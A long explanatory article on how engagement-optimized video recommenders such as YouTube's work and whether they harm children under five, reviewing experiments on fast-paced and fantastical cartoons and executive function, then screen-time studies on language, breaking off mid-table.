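# When Optimizing for Engagement Harms Users Who Cannot Judge Their Own Interests

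## What is engagement optimization, and why are children under five a hard case for it?

Engagement optimization means designing or training a service to increase its measured use, such as watch time, clicks, session length, and return visits. Video sites do this mostly through the recommender system, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. YouTube says on its company blog that recommendations drive more of its viewing than channel subscriptions or search do.

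Companies that optimize for engagement measure what people do and treat it as evidence of what is good for them, because they can't measure how much good a video does the person watching it. This assumption is reasonable for most adults most of the time, and when it is wrong, an adult can often notice and do something about it. Children under five use the same kind of service, and very often the same service, but are much less able to notice when the assumption is wrong.

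### How a recommender picks the next video

A large site holds billions of videos, too many to score individually before a page loads, so engineers split the job between two models. A candidate-generation model cuts the catalog to a few hundred videos that the viewer might plausibly watch, and a ranking model scores each of those. The viewer sees the videos with the highest scores. Google engineers published this design for YouTube in 2016. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of their paper on the blog The Morning Paper, quotes the goal of the ranking stage as predicting "expected watch time". YouTube has kept this basic design. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which explains how YouTube adapted a large language model to recommend videos, describes candidate generation, pre-ranking and ranking over a corpus of billions.

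The 2016 engineers trained the ranking model on impressions, which are the times the site showed someone a video. An impression that led to a click was a positive example, weighted by how long the person then watched. Impressions without a click were negative examples with a weight of one. This technique, called weighted logistic regression, estimates odds, which here are the total watch time divided by the number of impressions without a click. Suppose a site shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for four minutes each. The odds are 200/950, or about 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per impression. Another video, also shown 1,000 times, gets only 25 clicks, but each viewer watches for ten minutes. Its odds are 250/975, or about 0.26, so it ranks higher.

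YouTube used to rank videos by clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. When the company added watch time to the system in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change.

According to YouTube's help page, the video now playing is the main signal for the next suggestion, and watch history is the main signal for the homepage. With autoplay on, the next video starts by itself, so viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to continue, and a toddler who does nothing keeps adding watch time.

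Those minutes then go back into the training data. He and colleagues report that their model trains on roughly 250 million examples of recent and older viewing a day. Each example pairs a viewer's history, around a hundred videos in the published tests, with the video the viewer watched next. Recommendations therefore influence what people watch, which in turn influences later recommendations. Because the site suggests to each person what similar people have watched, an hour that one two-year-old spends on nursery-rhyme compilations also becomes evidence about what to show another. The system gets almost no evidence, good or bad, about videos it never offers.

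### Implicit and explicit signals

Watch time is an implicit signal, which is feedback that engineers infer from behavior. An explicit signal is feedback someone gives on purpose, such as a rating or a press of "Not interested". YouTube uses both. Its help page lists watch and search history alongside subscriptions, likes, dislikes, buttons for refusing a video or a channel, and satisfaction surveys.

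YouTube introduced the surveys because it came to distrust raw watch time. The blog post includes a personal admission of staying up late watching random videos instead of using the time to learn a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only videos rated four or five toward what it calls "valued watchtime". Few people rate everything they watch, so the company trained another model to predict the rating each person would have given. It checks those predictions against real ratings held out of training.

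YouTube in 2026 therefore optimizes for more than minutes watched. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, judge their changes to its recommender by "Online Satisfied Engagement", a proprietary measure that combines prolonged watch time with positive interactions such as likes and saves. Still, every component they name is something a viewer does on the site. Besbes (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, calls engagement signals "often only a crude proxy for user utility", since platforms rarely have data on utility itself.

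Fixes for engagement optimization, such as star-rating surveys, work less well for small children than for adults. Toddlers cannot read a survey, so any rating attributed to them is either a parent's guess or a model's extrapolation from older people's answers.

### Revealed preference and welfare

Revealed preference is the assumption that a person's choices show what the person prefers. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, now and later, regardless of what the person chooses. Engagement optimization depends on a link between the two. In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025) describe the argument they think the industry uses to make that link: the time a user spends watching is time she wants to spend watching, and what she wants is what is best for her. Writing as economists, they reject this argument.

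Engagement optimization is better for informed adults than it sounds. Adults know things about their own tastes and circumstances that no company knows. They have spent evenings watching videos and evenings doing other things, so they can compare the two. Someone who wakes up tired and cross about last night's viewing can watch less tonight or delete the app, and either choice changes the data engineers use to train the system. Because people correct their mistakes, their choices are a decent guide to their welfare over time.

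Personalization does seem to benefit such users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalized rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a bestseller list, though not evenly. They measured the gains as consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from choices, so the result depends on the assumption it seems to support, that people's choices reflect their interests. Only a few studies directly examine what a user lost by following a recommendation.

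Adults also misjudge their own interests. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips for a guest who was hoping somebody would take it away. In the paper's formal model, longer sessions mean happier users as long as impulse plays no part in the decision to continue. An adult in the guest's position can still ask the host to move the chips.

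### What a two-year-old and a four-year-old lack

Inferring what adults want from their engagement depends on four abilities. Foresight lets a viewer weigh the next video against a bad night's sleep. Viewers also need to know about the alternatives, because choosing one thing over another reveals a preference only if the chooser knew about both. Dissatisfied viewers must be able to stop, which shortens the session, and to complain by giving a low rating or changing a setting. Viewers without these abilities may still have long sessions, but those sessions can't be interpreted the same way.

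| Ability | Typical two-year-old | Typical four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Lives mostly in the present; cannot set tonight's sleep against the next video | Can talk about tomorrow and wait a little for a treat; cannot foresee slow, cumulative effects |
| Knowledge of alternatives | Knows the pictures on the screen and the toys in the room | Can ask for a favorite show by name; has no idea what else the catalog holds |
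| Power to stop | Can look away or wander off; cannot set a limit and keep to it | Can often work the device; seldom turns it off against a strong pull without help |
| Power to complain | Can fuss or say "no"; cannot explain what was wrong | Can call a video scary or boring; cannot read a survey or find the settings |

These ages are approximate, and children of the same age vary considerably. Four-year-olds know little about how the world works, and their executive function, the set of mental skills that control attention and action, is still immature. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group's *Screen use by children aged under five* (2026), an expert panel's report that the UK government commissioned to inform its advice to parents in England, notes that young children cannot clearly discern adverts, manipulative design or upsetting content, and so depend on adults to protect them.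 Children come to understand recommenders even later. Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025), a survey report by the UK communications regulator, found that 44% of eight- and nine-year-olds were aware that algorithms direct content to particular users. A four-year-old is very unlikely to know that watching one video leads to more like it.

The four-year-old is in some ways the harder case, because it is easy to treat a child who can talk as an adult customer. When a four-year-old says "I like it", that is good evidence of enjoyment but almost no evidence about the child's sleep, attention or vocabulary a year from now.

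### Judging, giving feedback and consenting

Judging, giving feedback and consenting are three different things that a small child cannot do, or can do only in part, and they are easily confused. Judging means working out whether the watching serves one's interests. Giving feedback means letting whoever runs the system know how the watching is going. Consenting means authorizing the arrangement, including the collection of viewing data, with enough understanding for the authorization to count.

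A person can have some of these capacities without the others. A four-year-old who shouts that a video is scary gives useful feedback without understanding what an hour a day of such videos might do. An adult who hates the feed but cannot find the settings can judge their own interests but cannot give feedback. A twelve-year-old may be able to do both and still be too young, in many countries, to agree to data collection without a parent.

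These problems have different remedies. A parent can consent on a child's behalf by ticking a box, but this doesn't show how the child is doing. A camera that could read boredom or delight from a toddler's face would improve the feedback, but it wouldn't show what is good for the toddler, who may be delighted and still need to go to bed. Only the inability to judge requires someone else to decide what is good for the child.

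### How much under-fives watch

The best figures for the youngest children come from a nationally representative study of babies in England, which the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group cites. At nine months, the babies spent an average of 29 minutes a day on screens, and 28% did not use screens daily. At age two, the same children averaged 127 minutes a day, and only 2% did not use screens daily. The group also cites Ofcom's 2025 survey, which found that 91% of three- to five-year-olds use video-sharing platforms.

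The 91% figure comes from parents, because Ofcom only questions children directly if they are eight or over. A regulator that wants a four-year-old's opinion therefore has the same difficulty as a video site. Ofcom's percentages also usually leave out the minority of small children who never go online, so the share of all three- to five-year-olds is probably somewhat lower than 91%. The figure counts any use, however brief.

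Other surveys have similar findings. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, a May 2025 survey of American parents, found that 62% of those with a child under two said the child watches YouTube, up from 45% in 2020, and 35% said the child watches it daily. Among parents of children aged two to four, 84% said the child watches YouTube and 51% said the child watches it daily. Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) reports that 40% of American children have a tablet by age two. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 65% of British parents of children between six months and two years say their child goes online.

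The 127 minutes of screen time, however, include television and whatever a parent picked, so they don't show how much an algorithm chose. Researchers have also mostly counted hours. Of the 622 studies of young children's screen time in a 2021 review that the advisory group cites, only 10% assessed what the children watched and only 7% assessed who they watched with.

The number of hours young children watch cannot by itself show whether engagement optimization harms them. For its choice of content to harm them, two things must be true. First, the content must leave them worse off, either directly, which experiments on fast-paced and fantastical video test for, or by crowding out sleep, play and talk. A recommender that favors frantic but harmless cartoons does not meet this condition. Second, the optimization must favor the harmful content, so that children see more of it than they would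 if videos were chosen another way. If a recommender does not favor harmful cartoons, they would do the same damage on a DVD, and the optimization is not the cause.

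## What do fast-paced and fantastical videos do to young children straight after viewing?

To test directly whether a video leaves children worse off, psychologists show it to some children, give others something else to do, and test them all straight afterwards. They have run these experiments since the 1970s, mostly with television cartoons. They usually test executive function, because it develops quickly in the preschool years and is correlated with success at school. Its main parts are inhibition (holding back an automatic response), working memory (keeping information in mind and working with it) and flexible switching between rules.

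Most of the experiments concern two features of a video, its pace and its fantastical events. Pace is how fast the sights, sounds and story change, and researchers often measure it in cuts or scene changes per minute. A fantastical event is one that breaks the rules of the real world, such as a character multiplying or passing through a wall. Many popular cartoons have plenty of both, so it was hard at first to tell which one affected children.

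### SpongeBob and Caillou

Most later work responds to an experiment by Lillard and Peterson (2011), in *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television*. They randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds, mostly white and from middle- to upper-middle-class families, to three groups of 20. One group watched nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, a cartoon about a sponge who lives under the sea. Another watched nine minutes of *Caillou*, a cartoon about an ordinary preschool boy. The third drew with crayons and markers.

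Each child then did four tasks. In a simplified Tower of Hanoi, the child moved two disks from one peg to another, one at a time and never with the bigger on top of the smaller. In Head-Toes-Knees-Shoulders, the child had to touch their toes when told "touch your head", and their head when told "touch your toes". In backward digit span, the child repeated a string of numbers in reverse order. In the delay-of-gratification task, the experimenter left the room for up to five and a half minutes, and the child got ten marshmallows or crackers for waiting, or two for ringing a bell to end the wait.

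| Task | SpongeBob | Caillou | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, share who solved it | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Head-Toes-Knees-Shoulders, average points | 19.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Delay of gratification, average seconds waited | 146 | 257 | 242 |
| Backward digit span, average points | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Lillard and Peterson combined three of the tasks into one score and analyzed waiting separately because it correlated poorly with the others. On the combined score, the SpongeBob group did clearly worse than the drawing group (p = .004, meaning a gap this large would occur about four times in a thousand if the activities made no difference). The difference between the two cartoon groups was borderline (p = .05). The SpongeBob group also gave up waiting sooner than either of the other groups. The groups hardly differed on digit span, which tests holding numbers in mind, so the SpongeBob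 group's difficulty was mainly in following awkward rules and waiting.

The testers did not know what half of the children had just been doing, but whether they knew made no difference to the results. A more serious weakness is that nobody tested the children's executive function beforehand. Random assignment evens groups out on average, but in groups of 20 a few unusually impulsive children can shift the mean. Parents' ratings of their children's attention were similar across the three groups, but this is only a rough check.

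The experiment could not separate the effects of pace and fantasy, because the fast cartoon was also the fantastical one. *SpongeBob* changed scene completely every 11 seconds on average and is full of impossible events, while *Caillou* changed scene every 34 seconds and has no such events. Lillard and Peterson had predicted that fast pace would cause the harm, and their headline finding was about pace, but they acknowledged this limitation and suggested that pace and fantasy might work together.

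### Separating pace from fantasy

*Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function* (Lillard, Drell and colleagues, 2015) reported three more studies, and a companion chapter, *Television and Children's Executive Function* (Lillard, Li and Boguszewski, 2015), describes how each one worked. In the largest, 160 four- and six-year-olds either played or watched a full 11-minute episode. Those who watched one of two fast, fantastical cartoons did worse than those who played. Children who watched *Arthur*, a slow and realistic cartoon, fell in between. The effect was about the same at both ages.

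Another 60 four-year-olds spent 22 minutes with *SpongeBob*, *Martha Speaks*, or a book version of *Martha Speaks* read aloud on tape. *Martha Speaks* is a public-television cartoon meant to teach vocabulary, but it is about as fast and fantastical as *SpongeBob*. In the episode the children saw, a school desk drops through the floor and flies through the air. Both cartoon groups did worse on the tests than the book group. The children did not learn the vocabulary words from either the cartoon or the book.

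The remaining study varied both pace and fantasy. Eighty four-year-olds took some executive-function tests, watched one of four cartoons for eight or nine minutes, and then took more tests. Two of the cartoons were fantastical, the fast *SpongeBob* and the slow *Little Einsteins*. The other two were realistic, the slow *Little Bill* and the fast *Phineas and Ferb*, from which the researchers had cut a talking platypus. Children who watched a fantastical cartoon did worse afterwards than those who watched a realistic one (p = .03), and pace made no significant difference.

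This study also weakens another explanation of the 2011 result, that *SpongeBob* is too old for four-year-olds. The producers of *SpongeBob* and *Phineas and Ferb* intend both shows for six- to eleven-year-olds, yet children who watched *Phineas and Ferb* did as well as those who watched *Little Bill*. Children who watched *Little Einsteins*, which is for four- to six-year-olds, scored as low as those who watched *SpongeBob*. However, the study used only one cartoon for each combination of pace and fantasy, so the effect of anything else that *SpongeBob* and *Little Einsteins* have in common would look like an effect of fantasy. The sample of 80 children, about 20 per cartoon, was also too small to rule out a modest effect of pace.

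A larger experiment with the same design had the same result. In *The Short-Term Impact of Animation on the Executive Function of Children*, Fan, Zhan and colleagues (2021) had 218 children aged four to seven each watch one of four 11-minute cartoons. Inhibition, working memory and flexible switching were all worse after the fantastical cartoons, and pace again had no effect. Inhibition dropped the most in the younger children. Fan and colleagues relied on parent questionnaires instead of testing the children before viewing.

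### How good is the evidence against fast pace?

*The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviews 15 papers covering 1,855 children aged two to seven. Besides the experiments above, it includes six that compared faster with slower videos, by Anderson, Geist, Cooper, Kostyrka-Allchorne, Sanketh, Rose and their respective colleagues.

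| Researchers | Children | Faster and slower video | Result after the faster video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 72, aged 4 | Two edits of *Sesame Street*, 40 minutes | No difference in persistence or impulsivity |
| Geist and Gibson | 62, aged 4 to 6 | *Power Rangers* or *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, 30 minutes | More switching between activities |
| Cooper and colleagues | 37, aged 4 to 7 | Two edits of an adult reading a story, 3.5 minutes | Fewer errors overall; four-year-olds directed their attention less well, six-year-olds better |
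| Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues | 70, aged 2 to 4½ | Two edits of an adult reading a story, 4 minutes | More switching between toys |
| Sanketh and colleagues | 279, aged 4 to 6 | *Tom and Jerry* or *Barney*, 10 minutes | Slower at simple puzzles and sorting |
| Rose and colleagues | 41, aged 3 and 4 | Two episodes of *Postman Pat*, 15 minutes | No difference in problem-solving |

Lillard and Peterson, Geist and Gibson, and Sanketh and colleagues each compared two quite different programs and found harm after the faster one. Researchers who varied only the speed of a single program or story got mixed results. Much of the case against fast pace therefore comes from experiments that could not separate its effects from those of other differences between the programs.

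The toy-switching result is the main exception. Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues used the same story in both videos, watched the children play before and after viewing, and included two-year-olds. A child who moves quickly between toys may just be lively, but the finding is a reason not to declare fast editing harmless for the youngest children. The reassuring results have limits too. Lillard, Li and Boguszewski point out that the cut rate of *Sesame Street* doubled between 1980 and 2000, so the fast edit Anderson's team made in the 1970s was slow by later standards. Rose and colleagues matched the content of their two episodes so closely that the difference in pace was small.

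Researchers also disagree about what counts as fast. Some count camera cuts, some count complete changes of scene, and some use software to measure how many pixels change. As a result, Sanketh and colleagues used *Tom and Jerry* as their fast cartoon, while Fan and colleagues used it as their slow one.

A video's pace affects where children look while watching more clearly than it affects their thinking afterwards. *Passive and active screen time relate differently to attention in preschool children*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which faster television captured much more of children's visual attention, while slower television better supported sustained attention, especially in younger children. The children understood both about equally well. A fast video could therefore hold a child's gaze and increase watch time without measurably harming executive function.

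### Measuring eyes and brains during the cartoon

Test scores after a video don't explain how it affected the children. In *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows*, Li, Hsueh and colleagues (2020) looked for the mechanism in three experiments with Chinese preschoolers aged four to six. Other researchers had found that Chinese preschoolers scored higher on executive function than American children of the same age, so it was unclear whether fantastical cartoons would affect them in the same way.

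In the main experiment, 30 children watched about 19 minutes of *Tom and Jerry*, 30 watched an episode of *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* of about the same length, and 30 continued their normal classroom activities. Two coders counted 46 physically impossible events in *Tom and Jerry*, such as Jerry floating into the air, and 17 in *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. The two videos had almost the same pace, at 29 and 31 scenes a minute. Afterwards, the children did backward digit span, a task where they sorted the same items by changing rules, and the Day-Night task, where they had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon.

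The *Tom and Jerry* group scored lowest. In a chapter on what appears to be the same experiment, Lillard, Li and Boguszewski report that this group scored 0.66 standard deviations below the *Mickey* group and 0.76 below the classroom group, which are fairly large differences. But *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* is educational and told one continuous story, whereas the *Tom and Jerry* video combined three separate episodes full of comic violence. Namazi and Sadeghi raise both problems. Either could tire or excite a child even without fantasy.

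In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 20 children. Those watching *Tom and Jerry* made more and shorter fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot). Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the cartoon kept pulling attention from place to place, which would use up mental resources the children needed for the tests.

They also used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that is heavily involved in executive function. Among another 20 children, those who watched the more fantastical cartoon showed more activity there. Lillard, Li and Boguszewski reported more mixed results in an earlier description of what seems to be the same work. They found no significant difference in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, over the first six minutes as a whole. Activity was higher for *Tom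 and Jerry* during parts of the first four minutes and then tended to be higher for *Mickey*. They suggest that the children worked hard to process the fantastical cartoon until they became overloaded or gave up. That is possible, but the researchers can interpret both high and low activity as signs of overload, so they need another way to test the explanation.

### Toddlers and Looney Tunes

*Tom and Jerry* and *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* also look different. Flicker and hard edges draw the eye automatically, a property vision researchers call salience. Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025) note in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons* that an earlier analysis of the clips from Lillard's experiments found more of these features in the shows that lowered children's scores. They therefore tried to vary fantasy while keeping salience the same, and they tested much younger children.

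They took eight pairs of clips from old *Looney Tunes* cartoons. Both clips in a pair came from the same episode and had the same characters, but only one showed an impossible event. In one such event, Daffy Duck appears to multiply to perform a dance routine. Each set of eight clips lasted two minutes and 18 seconds, and the toddlers saw it three times in a visit, for about seven minutes in all.

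The participants were 36 toddlers aged 18 months, nearly all with university-educated parents in central London. Each toddler visited the laboratory twice, about nine days apart, and saw the fantastical clips on one visit and the realistic clips on the other. Half saw the fantastical clips first. Essex and colleagues could therefore compare the same child after each type of clip, which removes much of the noise in comparing small groups of different children.

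Telling an 18-month-old to ignore something doesn't work, so the researchers used a task that toddlers can learn from rewards. Sitting on a parent's lap, the toddler looks at a star in the center of a screen. A black circle, the distractor, flashes on one side for a fifth of a second. A second later a red circle appears on the other side, and when the toddler looks at it, it turns into an animated animal with sound effects. If the toddler looks to that side before the red circle appears, the animal appears sooner. The sides stay the same throughout a visit, so the toddler can learn that the black circle means an animal is coming on the opposite side.

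An eye tracker recorded the toddlers' saccades, which are quick jumps of the eyes. A trial counted as an anti-saccade if the toddler looked at the reward side in anticipation without looking at the distractor first. It counted as a pro-saccade if the toddler looked at the distractor and failed to anticipate the reward. It counted as a corrective saccade if the toddler looked at the distractor and then quickly at the reward side. The toddlers did 15 trials before the first showing of the clips and 15 more after each of the three showings.

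After the first showing, toddlers made anti-saccades about 30 percentage points more often than at the start of the visit, whichever clips they had watched. By the third showing, the increase had grown to 45 points on the realistic visit but stayed at 28 points on the fantastical visit. Toddlers therefore stopped improving after the first showing of fantastical clips, though they still did better than when they arrived.

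The statistical support for this is weak. The difference in learning between the two visits had a p-value of .04, and the overall difference between the visits was not significant. Essex and colleagues report a small effect size for the divergence, 0.20 standard deviations. By the last set of trials, they had usable data from only 26 toddlers on the fantastical visit and 25 on the realistic one.

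Pro-saccades, or looks toward the distractor, declined by about the same amount over the session on both visits. If fantastical clips had mainly weakened the toddlers' ability to resist the distractor, we would expect more of these looks. The visits differed instead in the toddlers' anticipation of the reward, which depends on learning and motivation as well as inhibition. Essex and colleagues acknowledge that their task cannot distinguish attraction to the distractor from failure to learn that looking the other way earns the reward.

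While watching the cartoons, toddlers fixated for about as long during fantastical clips as during realistic ones, roughly 460 to 490 milliseconds. After fantastical clips, they were also no quicker to look at the distractor. Neither result fits the idea that impossible events make attention more easily captured by whatever flashes or moves. Essex and colleagues conclude that the toddlers probably tired from trying to process events that made no sense, and had less control left for the task. They also suggest that the shorter fixations Li and colleagues found may be partly due to visual differences between the cartoons.

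The clips were matched well but not perfectly. The fantastical clips had 19 cuts to the realistic clips' 14, and about 23% more flicker, rising to about 35% during the impossible events. None of these differences was statistically significant, and further tests gave moderate evidence that flicker was equal. But with only eight pairs of clips, a real difference could easily go undetected, and all three differences fit the view that salience is to blame.

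### Experiments that found no effect, or a benefit

Not every experiment has found that fantasy does harm. In a 2019 experiment that Namazi and Sadeghi review, Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues showed 187 children aged three and a half to five a five- or six-minute video of an adult reading a picture book. Some children saw a reading of *Room on the Broom*, a fantastical story, and the others saw a reading of a realistic story about Charlie and Lola. Those who saw the fantastical story did better on the Day-Night task. It may matter that they mainly heard about the impossible events from an adult, rather than seeing them happen, as they would in a video of a flying desk. The reader's face and voice may help a child treat the story as make-believe.

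Two experiments with *Dr. Panda*, a children's game, also suggest that the effect of fantasy depends on whether children play or watch. Four- and six-year-olds either played a fantastical version or watched a video of the same events. Inhibitory control fell after watching but not after playing, and the players judged the events to be less fantastical. With a realistic version, inhibitory control improved after both playing and watching. This complicates the other experiments, because children may do worse after a fantastical cartoon than after a realistic one only because the realistic one helped. To show whether fantasy does harm, a study must compare viewers with children who watched nothing, or with the same children before viewing. Wang and Moriguchi ran a similar experiment with 32 children and five-minute sessions, and found no change in flexible switching or brain activity.

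More fantasy does not always mean a bigger effect. Jiang and colleagues, also in Namazi and Sadeghi's review, showed 143 five-year-olds one of three episodes of a Chinese cartoon, with a low, medium or high level of fantasy. The children who saw the medium episode did worst on inhibition and flexible switching, while working memory did not differ between the groups. If every impossible event used up more of some limited resource, the children who saw the high-fantasy episode should have done worst.

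The 2025 preprint *Is watching television really detrimental to the executive functions of young children?* used eye-movement tasks similar to those of Essex and colleagues, but tested 65 children aged five to seven both before and after viewing. Fantasy had no significant effect. The children were several years older than the London toddlers, which could explain the difference, although Rhodes and colleagues did find an effect at a similar age. They tested 80 five- and six-year-olds before and after a full episode of *Little Einsteins* or *Little Bill*. Inhibition, working memory and flexible switching were worse after the fantastical cartoon, but planning was no different.

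### Combining the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect that small samples cannot show reliably. Hinten, Scarf and Imuta published one on this subject in *Developmental Science* in 2025. *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* (Dolan, 2025) reports its main results and includes an interview with Hinten.

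A combined analysis of 19 studies, with 1,431 children aged one and a half to ten, found no significant overall effect of pace. Pace had a more negative effect on attention and inhibition than on complex skills such as planning, so an average close to zero could hide a small effect on the abilities that parents worry about most.

For fantasy, they combined 16 studies covering 1,297 children aged one and a half to six. Children did worse on tests straight after fantastical programs than after realistic ones. Dolan describes the reduction as moderate, and Hinten says the difference "was not especially large". Neither the child's age or sex nor the length of the video clearly affected the size of this gap. Results varied widely between studies, and in some, children did better after fantasy.

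Results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to what any particular cartoon will do. Part of the variation probably comes from how researchers define fantasy. Hinten and colleagues' examples include talking animals, while Lillard and colleagues count only physically impossible events and treat *Arthur*, whose hero is a talking aardvark, as realistic. Under the broader definition, both sets of *Looney Tunes* clips would be fantastical.

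The finding is also recent. In a doctoral thesis, *The short- and long-term effects of television pace and fantasy rates*, Hinten (2021) carried out earlier meta-analyses and a partial replication of the SpongeBob result, and concluded that the relationships were weak and non-significant for both fantasy and pace. Four years later, the effect of fantasy was significant. The effect may be real, but it is unlikely to be large, since it appears or disappears as researchers update the evidence.

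Several of the best-known results also come from small samples, with p-values between .01 and .05. A small experiment reaches significance only if it observes a big difference, so significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the effect. Only seven of the 15 papers that Namazi and Sadeghi reviewed tested the children before viewing. The reviewers consider the evidence clear enough to dismiss pace as a cause of poorer executive function. They call the overall effect of fantasy unclear, though fairly consistently negative for inhibition.

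### Why might an impossible event tire a child?

Lillard, Li and Boguszewski propose that watching a cartoon and doing an executive-function task draw on the same limited mental resources, so a child who has used them on the cartoon has fewer left for the task. There are three main candidates for what uses these resources up.

One explanation is that the videos repeatedly capture children's attention. Children automatically turn toward surprising events, and dozens of surprises in a few minutes might wear out their attention. Li and colleagues recorded eye movements that fit this explanation, but the eye movements that Essex and colleagues recorded do not fit it. If the explanation is right, fast cutting should also be exhausting, because each cut makes viewers reorient, but experimenters have struggled to show that fast cutting has this effect.

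Another explanation is the effort of making sense of impossible events. Even infants expect objects to be solid and to fall when nothing holds them up. A child who sees a desk drop through a floor may keep trying to work out why and miss the next part of the story. Essex and colleagues chose 18-month-olds partly because toddlers of that age can notice when a sequence on screen doesn't fit together but can't yet use the story to explain it. An older child can reason that SpongeBob stretches because he is a sponge. This explanation fits Fan and colleagues' finding that younger children's inhibition fell most, and an unpublished experiment described by Lillard, Li and Boguszewski, in which *SpongeBob* had no effect on undergraduates. It fits less well with the meta-analysis, in which age made no difference, or with the finding that a medium-fantasy episode did the most harm.

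The third possible explanation is salience, which would mean that the harm comes from fantastical cartoons flickering and flashing more, and not from the fantasy itself. The *Looney Tunes* experiment is the best evidence against this explanation. A replication with more clips, matched more closely, would make the case against it much stronger.

Of the three explanations, the effort of making sense of the video currently fits the evidence best, mainly because the other two have done poorly in experiments designed to test them. But no one has measured the resource that is supposed to run out. Lillard, Li and Boguszewski mention neurotransmitters and glucose as possibilities, but also suggest that the mind may instead stop assigning effort to a hopeless task. Excitement could also be responsible, since very high arousal makes it harder to process information. They suggest testing this by measuring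 heart rate and skin conductance.

Which videos suit a child depends on which explanation is right. If salience were the cause, software could measure flicker and filter out the videos with the most. If children instead struggle to make sense of events, the same video could tire an 18-month-old and amuse a six-year-old, and an adult might solve the problem by explaining what is happening.

### What minutes in a laboratory cannot show

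These experiments measured children within minutes of a single viewing. Lillard and Peterson say they don't know how long the effect lasts, and Essex and colleagues list its duration as an open question. If it fades within fifteen minutes, a parent could manage it by not scheduling a lesson straight after cartoons. Long-term studies are needed to find out whether repeated short-term effects add up to a lasting one.

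Most of the clips also ran for between four and 23 minutes, far less than a typical two-year-old's daily screen time. Longer viewing might do more harm, or children might get used to it. In the *Looney Tunes* experiment, the toddlers saw the same impossible events three times, and the gap between the two visits was widest at the end, so familiarity did not help them over that short stretch. But three showings are far fewer than the dozens of times small children often watch a favorite video.

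Hinten emphasizes in the interview with Dolan that children in the experiments could not choose what to watch, for how long, or with whom. At home, children often pick what they watch, stop when something else catches their interest, and have a parent or sibling nearby to talk to. *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms*, a 2025 paper, similarly notes that laboratory researchers can isolate a feature such as pace only in conditions unlike real viewing, and that it is unclear how their results apply to viewing that accumulates over years.

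The videos were mostly professional television, including cartoons up to 90 years old. Essex and colleagues suspect that makers of online videos are less likely to match them to what young viewers can follow, which could make the effects worse. To isolate the effect of fantasy, Essex and colleagues chose clips with very little dialogue and smoothed the transitions between them. But a child on a video site may get fast cuts, flicker, noise and impossible events all at once, and their effects could add up.

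Very few of the participants were under three, and many of the samples came from well-off families. The tests were also narrow. They did not measure sleep, language or enjoyment, so a child who lost a few points on the Day-Night task may still have enjoyed the video.

The experimenters also did not offer the children another video when the first one ended, as autoplay does. If inhibition is weaker for a while after a fantastical cartoon, children would find it hardest to stop watching during that time. An experimenter could test this by letting children decide when to turn the screen off.

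## Do the effects last, and what advice do they support?

Researchers can't assign two-year-olds to watch cartoons for three hours a day until they start school, so they study lasting effects by comparing children who already watch different amounts. Cross-sectional studies measure viewing and development at the same time, while longitudinal studies measure viewing first and development months or years later. Most of this research counts only hours, so it is poor evidence on whether the brief effects of fantastical cartoons add up, but better evidence on whether children who watch a lot fall behind, and by how much.

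### Screen time and language

In *Longitudinal Associations Between Screen Time and Children's Language, Early Educational Skills*, Gath, Horwood and colleagues (2025) used data on 6,281 children born in New Zealand around 2010. When the children were two, their mothers estimated how long each child used screens at home on a weekday and how long a television was on in the background. When the children were four and a half, interviewers tested their vocabulary, counting, writing and letter knowledge, and parents rated how well their child communicated and got on with other children.

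The quarter of children with the most screen time had at least five hours a day, including background television. They scored 0.58 standard deviations lower on language than the quarter with the least, who had 75 minutes or less. The gap fell to 0.43 standard deviations when Gath and colleagues adjusted for family background, including the mother's education and neighborhood deprivation but not household income.

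The gap probably shrank by more than the quarter these figures suggest. The F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, fell from 108 to 9.8. F changes roughly with the square of the gap, so a reduction of only a quarter would have left it near 60. The adjusted scores also vary much less than real children's scores, which suggests they are the model's predictions. Predictions for the heaviest viewers would still include the effect of their mothers' lower education. A rough calculation from the F statistic puts the adjusted gap nearer 0.2.

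*Children of the 2020s* (Fish, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the caregivers of 4,758 two-year-olds in England. The children averaged 127 minutes of screen time a day. Caregivers reported which of 34 common words the child could say.

| Children grouped by screen time | Average minutes a day | Share of the 34 words they could say |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 44 | 65% |
| Second fifth | 86 | 68% |
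| Third fifth | 119 | 59% |
| Fourth fifth | 167 | 58% |
| Highest fifth | 313 | 53% |

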